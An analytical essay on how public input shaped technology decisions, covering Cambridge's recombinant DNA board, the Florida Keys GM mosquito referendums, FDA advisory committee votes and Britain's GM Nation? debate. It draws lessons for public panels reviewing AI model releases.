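There is strong evidence that the board determined the conditions on the research, because the ordinance cites its report as their source. The evidence that it determined the decision to allow the research at all is weaker. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that the mayor proposed a complete ban, lost, and then joined the other eight councillors in voting for the board's recommendations. The council had split 5–4 over a pause, so it may have needed a unanimous citizens' report to reach agreement, but nobody can know how it would have voted without one. One councillor gave a different reason for allowing the work, saying that scientists would otherwise do it "in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring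 town.

The board had a narrow view of the danger. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, told The Harvard Crimson that almost all the debate concerned accidents and that people ignored deliberate misuse, such as bioterrorism. The board's instructions encouraged this focus because they concentrated on containment and accidents. But the city could return to the subject, and in 1980 the council reactivated the board to study commercial manufacturing with the same techniques (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*).

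### Two votes on mosquitoes

The mosquito control district in the Florida Keys wanted to test a way to reduce the number of mosquitoes that spread Zika and dengue. The British company Oxitec had engineered male mosquitoes, which do not bite, to pass on a gene that kills their offspring. In August 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a trial in Key Haven, a community of about 1,000 people.

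That November, Key Haven and the rest of Monroe County voted separately. Florida Politics' *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test* gives the results.

| | For the trial | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Key Haven | 224 (35%) | 419 (65%) |
| Monroe County | 23,218 (58%) | 16,912 (42%) |

A county vote alone would have hidden Key Haven's majority of 195 behind an opposing majority of more than 6,000. The ballot wording may have helped the supporters. ContagionLive's *Election Results Show Split on Using GMO-mosquitoes in Florida* quotes Key Haven's ballot, which described the target as "an invasive mosquito that carries mosquito-borne diseases" and mentioned no risks.

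Both votes were non-binding, and the district's five elected commissioners would make the final decision. Voters also had some power over the commissioners, since three of the five seats were up for election on the same day, and one commissioner lost his seat after 20 years (WLRN, 2016).

The board's chairman, Phil Goodman, told KFF Health News that he thought Key Haven's voters had received bad information about safety, but he expected the board to go ahead with the trial elsewhere in the county. The board approved a contract with Oxitec by three votes to two, according to Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward*. Goodman said only two precincts in the county had voted against the trial, which left him plenty of other places to consider.

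Oxitec released its first mosquitoes in the Keys in spring 2021, on Cudjoe, Ramrod and Vaca Keys. By then it had developed a new strain, and the Environmental Protection Agency had taken over from the FDA as the federal regulator. The mosquito board approved the new trial in 2020 without another referendum.

Key Haven's vote was probably the reason the trial was not held there. The original plan named the community, the FDA had already cleared the trial there, and the chairman began talking about other places as soon as residents voted no. The long delay leaves some doubt, since Oxitec might have chosen new sites for its new strain anyway. There is less evidence that the county's vote was decisive. It made it politically safer for the commissioners to approve the trial, but they might have done so without it.

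### Experts and patients at drug hearings

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States without the FDA's approval. For difficult cases, the agency can ask an advisory committee to discuss the evidence in public and vote, but the vote is not binding.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found that the FDA's actions matched 262 of 298 advisory committee votes between 2010 and 2021, or 88%. An earlier study, described in BioWorld's *FDA to advisory committees*, found 78% agreement across 376 votes from 2008 to 2015. The FDA eventually approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported and a third of those they opposed. Approvals after negative votes took a median of almost two years, and new evidence had sometimes appeared by then.

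Some agreement would occur by chance, because both the committees and the FDA favour most drugs. If the FDA had approved the same share of new drugs without regard to the votes, its decisions would still have matched about 62% of the votes. They actually matched 88%, so the votes and decisions are connected, but this doesn't show that the votes caused the decisions. Daval and colleagues point out that committees may persuade the FDA or predict what it was going to do anyway, or their votes may reflect how the FDA organised the meeting.

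These votes are mainly expert advice. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, found that a typical meeting between 2013 and 2022 had one patient representative and one consumer representative. These representatives could tip a close vote, but Daval and colleagues did not measure their effect separately. At 38% of meetings, at least one of them was active in an advocacy organisation that received money from drug companies, and at 11%, the money came from the company whose drug was under review.

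Other members of the public can testify but not vote. Researchers studied 1,481 testimonies from FDA advisory committee meetings between 2015 and 2023 and found that 82% of speakers supported approval and 11% opposed it, according to HealthDay's *Most speakers at FDA advisory committee meetings support drug approval* (2025). Among patients who had taken the drug, and their families, 99% supported it. Leah Rand, who led the study, asked in Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings?* (2025) whether people with bad experiences were missing. Someone who left a trial because of side effects has less reason to travel to a hearing, and drug companies often pay for supporters' travel.

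Rand says her data cannot connect testimony with committees' votes. Such a connection is hard to establish because committees supported 68% of the new drugs they voted on in Daval and colleagues' study. A speaker who praised every drug would have agreed with the committee about two thirds of the time, even without changing anyone's mind.

Eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, comes closest to showing that patients influenced the decision. A committee voted 7–3 against approval because the evidence of benefit was insufficient, but the FDA approved the drug in 2016 after a strong campaign by patients and families. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Role of Patient Advocacy in the AdComm Process* recounts that a senior official, Ellis Unger, objected that listening to patients did not mean "basing drug approvals on anecdotal testimony that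 is not corroborated by data".

Even this decision has another possible explanation, because the official who overruled the reviewers had also worried that a rejection could ruin the manufacturer, according to *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026). The review found 15 studies of influences other than clinical evidence. The most consistent finding was that committees and the FDA agreed. The evidence that outside pressure affects how long reviews take was more limited, and it does not show that pressure changes the decision.

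The FDA also decides whether to hold a drug committee meeting at all, so the public's right to testify at one guarantees little. It held 50 of these meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. In 2025 it held only seven and went against three of the votes, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Drug committee meetings resumed in April 2026 after a nine-month gap.

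### GM Nation

In summer 2003, the British government sponsored GM Nation?, a national debate on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. *The origins of the debate* explains that the government had promised to take the findings into account, which gave the public an advisory role. People could attend local meetings or fill in a questionnaire.

*The politics of GM in the UK*, written by campaigners, reports that more than 37,000 people took part in the UK's public debate on GM crops and that 86% opposed growing them. The debate's final report found little support for early commercialisation. Some participants suspected that the government had already decided. According to FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003), the report recorded a belief that the debate was "only a camouflage and its results would be ignored".

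Because anyone could take part, the debate attracted people with strong views. Ipsos' *GM Food* describes a survey of the wider public straight afterwards, in which 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. The questions were not identical, but opposition was clearly less widespread than the debate had suggested. The independent evaluators still found that their survey supported several of the debate's main conclusions. For example, 85% of people thought not enough was known about long-term health effects. The debate was therefore more reliable in showing why people were uneasy than in showing how many opposed GM food.

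In March 2004 the government backed one GM maize, with conditions, and opposed GM beet and oilseed rape. Four-year farm trials had found that the beet and rape were worse for wildlife than conventional crops and that the maize was better. The public debate had not distinguished between the crops in this way, so the trials explain the decision better than the debate does. Bayer abandoned the maize a few weeks later and said that the conditions made it uneconomic. Public hostility may have made the government more cautious and the market less attractive, but there is no good evidence that the debate was decisive.

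The debate's timing also limited its influence. Its report came out on 24 September 2003 and the trial results on 16 October, so participants could not discuss the evidence that mattered most. GMWatch's *Government face GM debate criticism* (2003) reports that a parliamentary committee called the exercise "an opportunity missed" and blamed a lack of money.

### How often governments adopt an assembly's recommendations

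The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020) collected 289 deliberative processes, including citizens' assemblies and smaller citizens' juries, but had data on implementation for only 55. The authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in 42 of the 55 (76%) and none in six.

These figures probably overstate how well governments did, because an authority that acted on a report has more reason to keep track of it. If every process without data fell short of the halfway mark, the success rate would be 42 out of 289, or 15%. The true rate is probably between 15% and the rate among processes with data.

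Authorities can also adopt proposals from the public without being influenced by them. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) followed 571 proposals from participatory processes in Spanish municipalities and found that authorities were more likely to carry out those that were cheap and did not challenge existing policy. A council that accepted nine easy proposals and rejected the one that mattered would have an adoption rate of 90%. If developers behave similarly, a recommendation to delay a flagship model would be unlikely to be adopted, because it is expensive and contradicts the company's plans.

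The result also depends on how people count adopted proposals. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on 146 of the 149 proposals from France's citizens' convention on climate "without filter". In 2021 the French news site *Reporterre* found that the government had taken up only about 10% of them unchanged. Ministers gave much higher figures, which included partial measures and work in progress.

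### Conditions that AI releases often lack

The table compares five conditions that could help public input work. A hosted AI model is one that users reach through the developer's own computers.

| | Cambridge | Florida Keys | New US drugs | GM crops in Britain | Hosted AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local site | One city | One neighbourhood | No | Farms, but under a national policy | No |
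| Authority that can refuse beforehand | City council | Federal regulator and local board | FDA | British and EU authorities | Usually only the developer |
| Time for the public | Six-month moratorium | Three months from FDA clearance to the vote | Weeks or months before a hearing | One summer | Set by the developer |
| Public data | Federal guidelines, and laboratory plans on request | Federal review | Trial data at open meetings | Farm trials, published after the debate | Developer's summaries |
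| Reversible | Yes, unless organisms escaped | Largely, because the offspring die | Sales can stop, but injuries may last | Partly, because pollen and seeds spread | Access can end, but some harm may last |

Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most. GM Nation had a licensing authority behind it but still had little traceable effect. The two clearest successes, Cambridge and Key Haven, each concerned a particular site and a body that could refuse permission. In both, the authorities could also make concessions to the public without abandoning the technology. Cambridge added safety rules, and the mosquito district moved its trial.

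An AI developer has no equivalent of moving to the next island, because a chatbot can reach users everywhere on the day it launches. The developer could make other concessions, such as leaving out a feature or launching first in countries where it has working safeguards. Cities, schools and hospitals can also refuse to use a model, but refusing does not protect them from a cyberattack by someone who does use it. The councillor's worry about basements in Belmont was a smaller version of this problem.

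Cambridge's moratorium was as important as its board. The members could spend four months asking questions because the council had stopped the experiments while they worked. An AI panel would likewise need someone to hold back the release while it deliberated. The law does not require this. OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused work for weeks, but neither has promised to do so for a public panel.

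Information about AI is also harder to obtain. Cambridge's board could ask for plans of the laboratories, and FDA committee meetings are normally open to the public by law. If a panel reviewing an AI system received only a company's summary, or a report as heavily redacted as METR's on Anthropic, it could not tell whether the missing evidence would have changed its mind.

A panel can more easily approve a release that can be reversed, because a mistake would do less harm. A developer could copy the idea of a field trial by giving a limited group access to a hosted model for three months, then asking a panel whether to extend access. This would suit a risk that builds slowly, such as overreliance. It would be a poor test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, since one user might do irreversible harm during the trial. It would not work for a model with published weights,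 because the developer cannot recall them.
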